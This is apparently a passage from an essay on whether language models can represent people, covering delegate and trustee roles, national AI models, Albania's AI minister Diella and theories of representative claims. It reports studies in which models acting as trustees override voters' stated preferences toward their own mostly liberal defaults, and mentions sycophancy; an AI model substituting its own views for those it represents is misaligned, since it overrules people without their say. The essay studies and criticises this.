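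| | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |

All four models moved towards their own defaults, which were mostly liberal. Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shift came mainly from Republican voters, as the table shows, and from poorer voters. Agreement with the default rose from 54% to 76% among people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000.

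A trustee might be useful on policies where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and agreement with the experts across all five policies rose from 68% to 87% among Republican voters. Claude Sonnet gained 17 percentage points as a trustee, Claude Haiku gained only 4, and GPT-4o mini did slightly worse than it did as a delegate.

Fulay and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between better-informed votes and more bias. Their data only partly support this, because the models' defaults on the consensus policies already agreed with the experts in almost every case. A trustee would have shown the same improvement whether it was reverting to its default or reasoning well about people's welfare. To tell the two apart, researchers would need policies on which a model's default is wrong.

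The wording of the policies also affected the votes. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted on behalf of every person to allow genetically modified food, but when the statement called for a ban, it voted for the ban 97% of the time. Claude Haiku did nearly the same. These results suggest that the models tend to rate any proposed change as beneficial. The immigration result held up better, though the effect was smaller. When the statement called for less immigration, the average share of votes against it rose from about 70% to about 88%.

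Some of the movement may not be bias. Claude Sonnet opposed a higher minimum wage by default, but it voted for one more often as a trustee (72%) than as a delegate (64%). Many of the imaginary voters would presumably earn more if the wage went up. One imaginary voter, Margaret Thompson, is a "staunch Republican" in poor health who supports a daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a state pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it gave the pension scores of 85 and 90 for her, compared with 50 and 40 without it. Whether a vote for the pension serves Margaret or overrules her depends on whether self-reliance is part of her interest or only an opinion about policy. One of the trustee prompts defined a person's benefit as "money, relationships, happiness, career", which largely leaves out principles like hers.

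A language model generated Margaret and all the other voters, including their politics, so the experiment cannot show whether the delegates predicted real people correctly or whether the trustees would have done them any good. The policies were all American, and the models are several generations old. In three of the four comparisons, the larger model of each pair diverged more between the two roles. Current models might diverge even more, but two pairs of models are weak evidence for a trend. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the test with real voters and newer models. They could then ask those voters which of the two votes they would rather have had cast for them.

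### What unions ask for and what models write

Both roles require some knowledge of the people represented. A delegate has to know what they want, and a responsive trustee has to know what they would object to. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) tested this knowledge with real groups and somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.

When a US federal agency plans a regulation, it publishes a draft, invites anyone to comment, and must respond to the significant points. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Comments can change the law. Among those linked to a provision that an agency later added, 26% had their wording taken directly into the final rule. Different groups also raised different concerns. Industry made 63% of its claims about economic costs and benefits, law firms made 67% of theirs about legal authority, and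 labour unions most often made claims about safety (39%).

Researchers asked five models how each of 558 proposed regulations should change. They used other models to split the replies and the human comments into separate claims and to judge which claims matched. Depending on the model, between 18% and 30% of its claims had also been made by a human commenter. Most of the rest made a new point about a topic that commenters had raised. The models resembled real commenters much more in style than in content.

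When a model and a person addressed the same point, the researchers counted how often they took the same side. GPT-4o mini agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with unions 38% of the time. Llama 3.3, a larger Meta model than the one behind the national models for India and Japan, agreed with unions 26% of the time. GPT-5 was more even, agreeing with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61% of the time, but unions were still the group it agreed with least. Human commenters agreed with one another 75% of the time overall.

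The models were also less confrontational than people. GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its claims, while people did so in 30% of theirs. About 60% of its claims were procedural, compared with 16% of the human ones, and it argued from experience in fewer than 1% of cases. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the legal language of the draft leads the models to write like lawyers and officials, though they did not test this. If they are right, a model that helped the water district's farmers comment on a draft bylaw might focus on the definition of "agricultural use" and leave out that the bill arrives in the middle of the irrigation season.

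Telling a model to write as a particular group helped very little. The researchers had each model write as seven kinds of commenter, such as a labour union or an industry body. The share of a model's claims that matched a human claim rose by at most 2.2 percentage points. The models covered 12 to 27 points more of what people had said, but for most of them this was largely because they wrote three to six times as many claims. The instruction changed which side a model took more than the arguments it used. Agreement with unions moved by only a few points for the OpenAI models, and for GPT-5 it fell from 61% to 56%. It moved by 10 to 18 points for the two Llama models. These scores pool all seven roles, so they do not show how well a model told to write as a union matched the unions.

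Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from other public comments raised the matching share from 18% to 25%, compared with 20% when it was given a role. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lack information about what groups want, and that better instructions cannot make up for that gap.

The benchmark rewards a model for making points that people made, which is closer to a delegate's standard than a trustee's. A point that no union thought of might still help its members. The comments also come from people and organisations with the time and skill to write them, who are not a representative sample of the public. But a model that says little about safety when safety is the unions' main concern also falls short as a trustee, because the unions' wishes are hardly "potentially relevant" to what it writes.

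### Overruling people and repeating their mistakes

Critics call trustees paternalistic because they override what people want for their own good. Other critics reply that a delegate who only repeats people's wishes also repeats their mistakes. In the water district, some farmers may oppose the charge because they believe the wells will last. If they are wrong, a delegate who faithfully argues their case makes it more likely that they will run out of water. Fulay and colleagues connect this problem with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false, which satisfies the user now but deprives them of accurate information later.

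The reply is strongest when the disagreement is about facts. The farmers want working wells, so a representative who corrects a false belief about the water table is helping them get what they already want. The reply is much weaker when farmers accept the forecast but think it unjust that people who grow food should pay, because hydrologists have no special knowledge of who ought to pay. Even the policies that Fulay and colleagues used for expert consensus mix questions of fact with questions of value. Researchers can establish that vaccines work, but whether a school should turn away unvaccinated children also depends on how much freedom parents should have.

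The models' record makes the charge of paternalism harder to dismiss. Pitkin's standard allows occasional conflict if the representative can justify it. Republican voters' agreement with the models' defaults rose from 19% to 62% when the models judged those voters' welfare instead of predicting their votes. That is a large and systematic conflict with one section of the public, and a trustee would need to justify it to those voters policy by policy. A trustee might be able to justify the pension to some of them, but no one would accept a policy just because the model tends to favor it.

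Scale makes the mistakes of both trustees and delegates worse. Burke's errors of judgment affected one city's representation, whereas a widely used model would make the same error for everyone it represents. Fulay and colleagues warn that a general move towards trustees could concentrate power in the companies that supply the models. A delegate at least makes different mistakes for different people, who can correct it by changing their instructions. But a model trained on a survey keeps the instructions people gave at the time, so it can continue to act on the farmers' mistaken belief about the wells after the farmers have given it up.

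People sometimes prefer a trustee. *Delegates or trustees?* (2009), a formal model of elections, shows that voters who care most about competence encourage politicians to act as trustees, while those who care most about shared opinions encourage them to act as delegates. Voters are most likely to choose on competence when they have little doubt about what the politicians themselves want. Users of a language model are seldom in that position because they do not know its default stances. Developers could change that with little effort by asking the model for its position without giving it a voter to represent, as Fulay and colleagues did, and publishing the answers.

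A model that only gives advice can often avoid the choice. It can tell the farmer that hydrologists expect the wells to fail within ten years, explain how sure they are, and then help write the objection if the farmer still wants to send it. The farmer still makes the decision, but now knows about the forecast. This does not work when a model casts a vote or summarises thousands of comments for an official, because it then acts before the people concerned have heard its reasons. A model summarising comments can report that 80% of farmers oppose the charge and include the forecast for the wells alongside that figure. If it changes the figure because of the forecast, the council will not learn how many farmers objected.

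## Standing for a people as a symbol: symbolic representation

On the symbolic view, a language model could represent a population the way a flag represents a country, without acting on people's behalf as a delegate or trustee does. The water district's model would represent the residents if they regarded it as theirs, regardless of its answers about the charge.

A flag represents people only to the extent that they take it to. Unlike a map, which can be checked against the land and stays accurate even if nobody trusts it, a flag contains no statement about the country that anyone could check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main question about a symbol is therefore what kind of response it produces in the people represented. In *The Concept of Representation*, Pitkin attributes that response more to feeling and habit than to reasons. The response can differ between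 groups, and it can end. South Africa's old flag stood for the country in the eyes of many white citizens but few Black ones, and a new flag replaced it in 1994.

A language model is an unusual symbol because it produces answers. Unlike a flag, it can embarrass the people it stands for by getting their history wrong or defending a policy they hate. On the symbolic view, such answers count against the model only if they change how people feel about it. A model could therefore match a population's survey answers closely and still fail as a symbol because nobody cares that it exists, and people outside the United States could take pride in a model that answers like an American.

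### What a community gains from a model of its own

When computers handle a language badly, its speakers often have to use the newest tools in English. They may come to feel, and others may assume, that their language is fit for the home but not for law or science. A capable model in that language is public evidence that the language is fit for those uses too, much as the first dictionaries were for many smaller European languages. To be such evidence, the model has to work well, but its opinions on taxes or marriage make no difference. This also matters morally if Fraser is right that justice requires people to be able to deal with one another as peers.

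On the symbolic view, the people concerned decide whether something represents them. No expert can tell Albanians that they are mistaken about what stands for Albania. By contrast, researchers choose the survey for a descriptive model, and someone has to decide what a trustee should count as a good outcome.

The argument that an AI system can provide role models is weak when the system merely answers as a group would, but stronger when members of the group built it. HUMAIN (2025), a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced that a team of more than 120 specialists, half of them women, had built its Arabic model. Saudi girls who read the announcement learn that women build such systems.

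A symbol can also be a cheap substitute for help. Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, cost about $550,000, according to SpaceDaily. At that price, a region without large technology companies can afford a model, but a government can also fund one instead of something more expensive, such as teachers for minority-language schools.

### National and regional models

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) presented Latam-GPT in February 2026. *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (Marca Chile, 2026), published on the country's official branding site, describes a platform "with a regional identity" that will make the continent "an active player in the digital economy". CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, similarly said that the region was joining the AI revolution "as an active participant" (IntelliNews, *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional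 AI sovereignty*, 2026). The statement about identity concerns how Latin Americans see themselves and how others see them, so testing the model's answers could not refute it.

The project also has testable aims. *What is Latam-GPT* (De Santos Pascual, 2026) lists reducing bias and giving "a more accurate representation of the region", which is a descriptive promise. Latam-GPT's model card, its accompanying technical description, promises better coverage of the region's expressions and cultural references than global models offer. A researcher could ask Latam-GPT and a global model the same questions about Colombian slang or Peruvian holidays and count the correct answers.

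The obvious global model to compare with Latam-GPT is Llama 3.1 70B, because CENIA built Latam-GPT on top of it. Llama 3.1 70B is a larger version of the Meta model that Agarwal and colleagues adapted for India and Japan. CENIA also developed the first version of Latam-GPT on Amazon's cloud. The Latin American part is the further training, for which the team has used court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to the think tank Brookings. Relying on Meta's model and Amazon's cloud weakens the project's claim to technological sovereignty, but it weakens Latam-GPT as a symbol only if Latin Americans mind.

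HUMAIN launched the HUMAIN Chat app in August 2025. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, called the launch "a point of pride for Saudi Arabia". Most of the announcement's other claims can be checked, including that the app understands several Arabic dialects and complies with Saudi data law. HUMAIN also states that Cohere, another AI company, used the MMLU test to confirm that HUMAIN's model is the most advanced Arabic model built in the Arab world. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, so a high rank is little evidence about values.

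The announcement also promises "deep alignment with Islamic, Middle Eastern, and cultural nuance". Nobody can test that until HUMAIN says which population it means. The announcement addresses Saudi citizens, more than 400 million Arabic speakers, and two billion Muslims. These groups only partly overlap, since most Muslims do not speak Arabic and millions of Arabic speakers are Christians. A symbol that people in Riyadh are proud of may also mean little to people in Morocco or Indonesia.

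Singapore's SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), released in 2023, raises a similar question about whose model it is. Testers can check how well it handles each language, but only people in Vietnam or the Philippines can say whether a model from Singapore stands for them. SpaceDaily also mentions UlizaLlama, a Kenyan model that provides health services for Swahili-speaking expectant mothers. It can do that well even if none of the mothers feel that it stands for them.

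### Chatbot politicians and officials

Some developers have offered chatbots as politicians. Silvija Vuković, writing for the political science blog *The Loop*, describes SAM, which Nick Gerritsen created in New Zealand in 2017 and presented as a neutral representative of all New Zealanders. The following year, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, Tokyo, as the human proxy for a robot. He said that AI would one day detect every citizen's political will in real time, making elections unnecessary. Vuković considers such promises populist because they set a pure people, whose will the machine can supposedly detect, against a corrupt elite.

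These are mostly promises that the software will act as a delegate, and its makers gave voters little evidence that it could. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* reports that SAM's makers promised "true representation" of people's wishes but posted nothing more about it on social media after March 2018, long before the country's next election in 2020. The public also took little interest. Kayser-Bril reports that, of two human candidates who promised to rely on AI, Andrew Gray won 99 of about 36,000 votes (0.3%) in a parliamentary election in northern England in 2023, and Victor Miller won 327 of about 11,500 (2.8%) when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024. Little-known candidates often do that badly, so the results can't show how much of the rejection was due to the AI.

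Albania's Diella is the most prominent case. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced it as the minister for artificial intelligence, although the decree approving his cabinet did not list it as a member. Its avatar is a woman in traditional Albanian dress, and its name comes from the word for sun. Battista and Rivas-de-Roca (2025) call Diella "a minister without a face, a body, or a personal biography", but Rama said in a speech published by the Albanian Government, "We gave this intelligence a face, a voice, a name." He also admitted that he found the idea absurd on some mornings.

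The Albanian Government's AI strategy, *Strategjia Kombëtare e IA-së 2030*, has purely symbolic passages, such as the hope for an Albania where every line of code carries "the echo of our mountains", which no one could check a program for. But Rama also promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", which prosecutors and auditors can check. By August 2026 the government had still not fully set out what Diella would do about tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

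When the government played a video message from Diella in parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and walked out. The message included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." They also disputed the election that had produced the parliament, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), so their protest was not only about the avatar. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had created "a second center of attention", and that the opposition ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's programme.

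Less has been reported about the wider public, and the two accounts here are commentators' impressions. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported pride among many people abroad, while Albanians at home, especially in rural areas with poor internet access, felt the experiment had little to do with their lives. Social Europe's *Albania’s AI Minister Cannot Fix What Citizens No Longer Trust* says many Albanians see the appointment as "another empty gesture". The Albanian Government reports 972,000 interactions with Diella by September 2025, but people who need a document from e-Albania may use the assistant without feeling anything about it.

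Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, says that people address her in the street as "Minister Diella". She is suing the government for €1 million, saying she agreed only to a year's use of her image for the portal's chatbot (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The government rejects her claim. Passers-by plainly know the minister's face, but they may be teasing her, and people can recognise a symbol without accepting it.

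### Pitkin's warning about manipulation

If acceptance is the only test of a symbol, it does not matter how the symbol came to be accepted. Pitkin saw that a leader could then qualify as a representative by using parades, uniforms and propaganda to shape the people's will to fit his own, instead of responding to theirs. Fascist theorists embraced that conclusion, and by their standard a dictator who excites people represents them better than a dull elected legislator who gets their roads repaired. Pitkin concluded that people's belief in a representative does not prove that the representative serves them.

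In March 2023, Romania's prime minister introduced Ion, an AI "councilor" that was supposed to summarise what Romanians wanted, and held a live conversation with it. Kayser-Bril reports that the conversation later turned out to have been staged. If it led viewers to trust Ion, their trust was not evidence that the software had understood anyone. In BiEPAG's *Albania’s AI Minister dilemma* (2025), a Tirana editor similarly calls Diella's debut "a carefully staged spectacle" and an extension of Rama's manipulative style of rule.

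Chatbots may make the problem worse. A flag looks the same to everyone, but Vuković points out that a chatbot can adapt its language to each person and build a sense of closeness in private conversation. A government could use the same chatbot as the national symbol and to persuade people to accept that symbol.

Defenders of the symbolic view can reply that acceptance counts for more when it lasts under free criticism. Manipulation usually depends on hiding something or silencing the people who would point it out. If newspapers, courts and opposition parties can attack a symbol for years and people still hold to it, deception is less likely to explain their support. Britons have long been free to campaign for a republic, so their continued support for the monarchy is stronger evidence than cheering crowds would be in a country that jails republicans. For the same reason, public enthusiasm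 for HUMAIN Chat is weak evidence in Saudi Arabia, where the state owns the company and punishes people who criticise the state online.

Diella has drawn plenty of criticism. Prosecutors have charged the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency that developed it, with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and nobody had been indicted by mid-August 2026. In September, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) pointed out the irony on the avatar's first anniversary. Rama now claims less for Diella. He told the UN General Assembly that month that "no machine carries democratic legitimacy" and that a person must answer for every public decision, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). There is no measurement of how many Albanians accepted Diella before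 these events, or how many do now.

Even lasting, well-informed acceptance would show only that people regard the symbol as theirs. The water district's residents could watch their wells run dry and still be fond of the district's model after years of open debate about it.

### A survey that nobody has run

No one appears to have published a survey on whether people regard Diella, Latam-GPT or HUMAIN Chat as theirs. The nearest research is about trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a Japanese experiment in which people trusted government chatbots more for simple, structured services, and a Portuguese survey in which people who found such AI useful were more likely to trust it. But people can trust a service, such as a foreign airline, without regarding it as their own.

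In Albania, researchers could add questions to the yearly opinion poll on trust in government that UNDP (2024) publishes, asking people whether they have heard of Diella, whether it belongs to "people like me" or to the government, and whether they would miss it if it disappeared. In the 2023 poll, 59% of respondents thought that the central government lacked transparency, so researchers would also need to ask about Rama and his government to avoid mistaking dislike of the government for dislike of Diella.

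An experiment could separate a national model's appeal as a symbol from the quality of its service. Researchers would show everyone the same replies, telling a random third that they came from the national model, another third that they came from an American one, and the rest nothing. If the national label alone made people more likely to call the model theirs, they would be responding to the symbol. To test whether acceptance lasts after criticism, the researchers could then tell half of each group about the main objections, such as the AKSHI investigation or Latam-GPT's American base, and question everyone again immediately and a year later. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), an experiment on how legitimate Germans found the use of AI in EU decisions, relied on volunteers who were better educated than the population. A study of whether a whole people accepts a symbol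 would need a representative sample.

It would also need separate results for different groups. Some observers have asked whether Diella will ever wear the costumes of other parts of Albania, and Latam-GPT's model card lists instruction training in Spanish, Portuguese and English but not in Quechua or Guaraní. In the water district, if 90% of the 600 townspeople and 20% of the 400 farmers called the model theirs, the total would be 620 of 1,000, and the council could announce that most residents had embraced the model even though four in five farmers had not.

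## Claims to speak for a group and the audiences that accept them

Outsiders often decide who speaks for a group, whereas on the symbolic view a people decides for itself whether a flag or a national model stands for it. In December 1955, on the fourth day of a boycott of the segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama, the mayor asked a delegation of Black residents, "Who is the spokesman?" Everyone looked at Martin Luther King, and the mayor told him to come forward and speak. *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, by the philosopher Wendy Salkin (2021), takes the scene from King's own account. Black residents had not formally elected King as their spokesman, but he went on to greatly influence what the rest of the city thought they wanted.

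Salkin and the political theorist Michael Saward both explain representation by what happens between speakers and listeners. Saward focuses on the claims people make, and Salkin on the audiences that treat someone as a spokesperson.

### Claims instead of a fixed will

Saward treats representation as a claim that people make and others accept, dispute or ignore, whereas many theorists treat it as a fact that an election produces. An elected politician makes such a claim every time she says what her district wants, and so does a rock star who speaks up for poor countries. On this view there are only "claims and their receptions", and representation is never a settled fact.

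Delegates and trustees both need a group whose wishes or interests someone can discover. Saward argues that a representative has to interpret the group first. A politician who calls her constituents "hard-working families" has chosen one of many possible descriptions. Saward accepts that the people exist before anyone describes them, but a claim to represent them can give them the sense of being a group. Hicks (2023) gives the example of "MAGA Republicans" in *Constructivist accounts of representation, in science and politics*. In his view, they did not exist as a group until Donald Trump presented himself as their representative in 2015. In the water district, dairy farmers and fruit growers might not see a common interest until a campaigner calls them "the people who feed this district".

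Claimants can't invent whatever they like, because audiences respond to ideas they already recognise. Audiences can also reject a claim. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, but Saward notes that the vote largely didn't support this portrayal.

Researchers who build AI representatives usually assume the opposite, and treat survey answers as what Fulay and colleagues call the "ground truth". If Saward is right, those answers are evidence about individuals, but they don't form a group's will until someone selects and arranges them. Gudiño-Rosero finds the same difficulty with political parties, whose positions are scattered across speeches, votes and policy documents. Anyone who reconstructs "the party's view" from these records has to combine them without erasing the members' disagreements.

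### A model "aligned with Japanese values"

Saward divides a representative claim into five parts. A maker claims to an audience that a subject (the would-be representative) stands for an object (the group as the claim portrays it). The fifth part is the referent, the actual people whom the object portrays. Saward compares the object to a Rembrandt self-portrait, which is a depiction of Rembrandt rather than the man himself.

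His own cases are politicians, parties and campaigners, so applying the scheme to a language model extends it. He does allow claims of the form "it represents", in which the subject can be a thing. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) cites his work, and researchers already make such claims about AI. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes training models to act as representatives of individual people, expressing the preferences of those "whom they stand for".

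Suppose a research team publishes a paper about a model "aligned with Japanese values". The table compares this paper with Saward's example of a member of parliament (MP).

| Part of the claim | An MP | The research paper |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The MP | The authors |
| Subject | The MP | The model |
| Object | The constituency's interests, as the MP describes them | The survey profile of "Japanese values" |
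| Referent | The constituency itself | The people of Japan |
| Audience | The constituency | The paper's readers |

The MP talks about herself to the people she describes, whereas the paper's claim is about something else and is addressed to other people. That makes it more like another of Saward's examples, in which someone tells Western politicians that the singer Bono symbolises the needs of indebted countries.

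The survey profile is a selective portrait even if every number in it is right. In the water district, a researcher could use the 1,000 answers to describe a community that supports the charge, since 56% said yes. Another could use the same answers to describe a town imposing its will on the farms, since six in seven supporters live in town. Both descriptions are accurate, but a model built to fit the first would probably defend the charge, while one built to fit the second might focus on fairness. The Japanese paper involves similar choices, such as whether foreign residents belong in the sample. Saward thinks that no portrait is the only faithful one, but that some are better than others, because claims draw on real people and truth matters.

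He also holds that people can always "read back" a claim, turning it against its maker with a question like "who are you to tell me what I want?" An MP's constituents can ask this at a public meeting, but a retired bus driver in Osaka will probably never see the paper, which is in English and written for specialists. The reviewers can check its statistics, but they may know too little about Japan to say whether the portrait is fair. Agarwal and colleagues partly solved this problem with their blind test, but they did not invite the Japanese evaluators to dispute the survey profile behind the trained model.

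Different audiences can also take the same phrase as different claims. Specialists may read "aligned with Japanese values" to mean that a model scored higher on certain survey questions. A firm that sells chatbots in Tokyo may read it as a promise that the model will suit Japanese customers, and may repeat it in advertisements without mentioning the survey. The firm then makes a new claim to the public, like those CENIA and HUMAIN made for their models.

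Saward warns that claims can silence the people they describe. Once a spokesperson speaks for a group, others may see no need to hear from its members, or may argue that the members must stay away. He adds that a small elite often controls the technologies and institutions through which people make claims. He borrows the phrase "usurpatory ventriloquism" from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. In the Japanese case, a company might consult the model about a new service and cancel its interviews with customers in Japan, even if the researchers never wanted this.

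But a claim to speak for people can also give them something to dispute. Saward points out that a group needs an identity before anyone can silence it by speaking for it, and that its members can use the same identity to object. If the profile is public, a Japanese consumer group can point to a particular line and say that it is wrong. Objecting would be much harder if the model's makers had never said whose values it was supposed to reflect.

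### How an audience makes a spokesperson

Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, studies informal political representatives, people who speak or act for a group on public matters although nobody elected or formally selected them. She argues that a person becomes an informal representative when and because an audience treats them as one, which she calls audience conferral. Unlike Saward, she doesn't think the person has to claim to represent the group. A woman may go to a council meeting to speak only for herself and become her neighbourhood's representative because the councillors treat her complaint as everyone's. Another may announce that she speaks for the neighbourhood but not become its representative because nobody listens.

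Salkin lists four actions by which an audience does this. Ascription is attributing what someone says to the group or its members. Credibility conferral is treating that person as a credible source on the group's values, interests or preferences. Testimonial reliance is depending on the person's word when trying to understand what members want. Invitation is asking the person to stand in for the group where its interests are at stake. An audience can do all of this without thinking about representation. The person has the role only for that audience and in that context, but gains what Salkin calls the power to influence, the ability to shape what the audience believes about the group.

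An audience can make someone a representative by mistake. Salkin imagines Ambor, one of the few Black students at an elite American university. In a seminar about growing up Black in the United States, her 14 white classmates all turn to her, although they know she grew up in Jamaica. Salkin thinks they are wrong to do so but that Ambor has become a representative anyway, because what she says will now affect what they believe about Black American students. She has also become one without wanting to, which Salkin calls conscription. Critics have hailed the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates as the voice of Black America, and he has said of his position, "I didn't ask for a crown."

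In her 2021 account, Salkin holds that the audience must be sincere. Montgomery's mayor met King and announced the next month that he had settled the boycott with three little-known Black ministers. Salkin argues that the mayor did not regard the ministers as representatives but pretended to, hoping that newspaper readers would believe him and that he could stop negotiating with King.

### A policy team asks a chatbot what farmers think

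Salkin wrote about people, but her four actions are also easy to see in an office that uses a language model. Suppose the water district's policy team has three days to brief the council about the charge. They ask a general-purpose chatbot what farmers think and get the answer that farmers resent the charge because they already carry the risk of bad harvests.

The team writes in its briefing that "farmers feel the charge ignores the risks they take", which is ascription. The chatbot's answer sounds well informed, so they treat the chatbot as credible and don't check what it said. When they need a compromise, they ask it which discounts farmers would accept and drop the ones it rates poorly, which is testimonial reliance. At a planning meeting they put the chatbot on a screen and have it respond to the draft on the farmers' behalf, which amounts to an invitation.

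It is less clear whether the chatbot is now an informal representative, since Salkin's definition refers to "an individual or group". The team could also find a farming yearbook credible and rely on it, and nobody would call the yearbook a representative. But the team goes further with the chatbot, treating its words as the farmers' own (ascription) and giving it the farmers' seat at the meeting (invitation). Whatever one calls the chatbot, it also has real power to influence, because the councillors' picture of their farmers now comes from it.

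The mistake can spread if a ministry reads the briefing and adopts the chatbot's account because the council did. Salkin calls this derivative uptake, and warns that it copies the first audience's errors and can keep new voices out. If the team privately thinks the chatbot's answer is worthless but uses it to avoid a difficult meeting with the farmers, the team is behaving like Montgomery's mayor. In that case, the councillors who believe the briefing are the ones who confer the role.

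### The conditions for conferring the role

Salkin argues that audiences have duties because they have this power. They should notice when they are treating someone as a spokesperson, and they may treat someone as one only if four conditions are met. It must be reasonable to believe that the person knows enough to speak for the group in that context. The person must be willing. Either the group has authorised them or it would. There must also be no presumption against giving them the role, or the audience must have good grounds for overriding that presumption.

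A model could meet the knowledge condition on a narrow subject. If its developers had trained it on interviews with the district's farmers and tested it on questions they had held back, the team would have some reason to trust it on those topics. The team has much less reason to trust a general chatbot, because the models that Spangher and colleagues tested seldom made the same points as real commenters.

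The willingness condition is harder to apply to a model, which will write that it speaks for farmers or that it does not, depending on the prompt. Neither statement is much evidence of a will. But Salkin includes this condition to protect reluctant people from a heavy responsibility. Unless models have interests of their own, the condition protects nobody and arguably does not apply.

Farmers could authorise a model, for instance through a vote of their association, but nobody asked them. If the team replied that the farmers would have agreed, it would be claiming the same knowledge of farmers that it went to the chatbot to get.

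In Salkin's main example of a presumption, members of dominant groups assume that any member of a subordinated group can speak for all of it, often because they fail to see its members as individuals. Asking a chatbot what "farmers" think invites a similar error, since a fifth of the district's farmers support the charge. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) gives the same warning about identity groups in its title.

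Another reason to presume against using the chatbot is that the real farmers live a short drive away and could speak for themselves. Salkin worries that outsiders will displace the people they speak for, and cites the journalist George Monbiot's complaint about Bono. Monbiot wrote that because world leaders see Bono as the representative of the poor, "the poor are not invited to speak". A chatbot costs less than a celebrity and is available at any hour, so it could displace people from much smaller meetings.

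Even so, Salkin thinks an outsider is sometimes the better representative. Undocumented seasonal workers on the farms may be afraid to complain at a public meeting about the water in their lodgings, but someone who does not risk deportation can raise it for them. A model trained on anonymous interviews with those workers might help in the same way, but someone would first have to gain their trust.

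### Duties that a model cannot carry

An audience may properly make someone a group's representative and still end up with a bad one. *Democracy within, justice without* (Salkin, 2021) sets out what informal representatives owe to the people they speak for. Salkin focuses on oppressed and marginalised groups, which often depend on such representatives because elected ones ignore them. Her account therefore fits the seasonal workers better than farmers who own their land, though much of it is sensible advice for anyone who speaks for others.

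Salkin's "democracy within" covers how representatives treat the group. They should consult its members, welcome criticism, and be open about their actions and reasons. They should also train possible competitors, so that the group does not depend on one person. "Justice without" means using their influence with outsiders to reduce the group's oppression. The two can conflict, as they would have if King had received a good offer that would expire before he could consult the bus riders. Salkin generally puts democracy within first, because an advocate who decides everything for an oppressed group risks becoming another of its oppressors. She allows exceptions, for instance when the group has authorised the representative or has others to speak for it.

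A model can help people carry out these duties but cannot take responsibility for them. It can draft a questionnaire for the farmers, but someone has to send it and act on the replies. The same limit applies to disavowing the role of spokesperson. In Stanford University's interview *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, Salkin says that people who never wanted to speak for a whole group may reject the role, object to the audience or ignore it. If a chatbot says it can't speak for farmers but then spends four paragraphs on what they think, and the team copies those paragraphs into the briefing, the disclaimer has no effect. Salkin notes that even a person's disavowal doesn't end the role, because only the audience can withdraw it.

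Therefore, either people bear these duties or nobody does. Salkin does not discuss this case, but her reasons for assigning duties suggest how to divide them. Representatives have stronger duties the more influence they have and the more willing they are to fill the role. People can be blamed if they knew, or should have known, that others would treat them as representatives. Those who profit from the role have less excuse for refusing its duties.

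By these standards, a company that sells councils a model as "the voice of the farmer" has taken on most of a representative's duties, because it knows how its customers will use the model, encourages that use and earns money from it. It should consult farmers, say which ones it consulted, and answer their complaints. The maker of a general chatbot cannot realistically consult every group that a user might ask about, but it could test whether its models present groups as more united than they are, and publish the results. When the model is a general chatbot, the policy team has the heavier duty, because it knew what was at stake and could have asked some farmers directly.

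Each side may try to pass the duty to the other. The maker tells customers in its terms of use to check important answers, and the customers reply that they bought the product to save themselves that work. Holding both responsible would be fairer to the farmers, who had no part in the sale and may learn of the briefing only after the council has voted.

### Telling representation from persuasion

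If an audience's acceptance is enough to make someone a representative, a skilled fraud can become one as easily as an honest advocate. Hicks summarises three related objections by the political theorist Nadia Urbinati: some people are much better placed than others to make claims and have them accepted; representatives who owe their position to an audience answer to that audience and not to the group; and an accepted claim may have no effect on policy. The objection about accountability is the most serious for the paper on Japanese values. Reviewers can reject the paper, but people in Japan who dislike its portrait have no comparable power over its authors.

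Saward can reply that he set out to analyse claims, not to judge them. Salkin can say that conferral determines only who is a representative, and that her conditions and duties determine whether the representation is good. Hicks proposes a practical test that treats a claim as a hypothesis about what troubles a group and what would help. Suppose the chatbot says that farmers oppose the charge because the bill comes during the irrigation season. The council could test this by sending the bill after the harvest. If 80% of farmers still objected, the explanation would look doubtful, however many councillors had found it convincing. But the test works only if there is a remedy that someone can try, and "aligned with Japanese values" doesn't suggest one.

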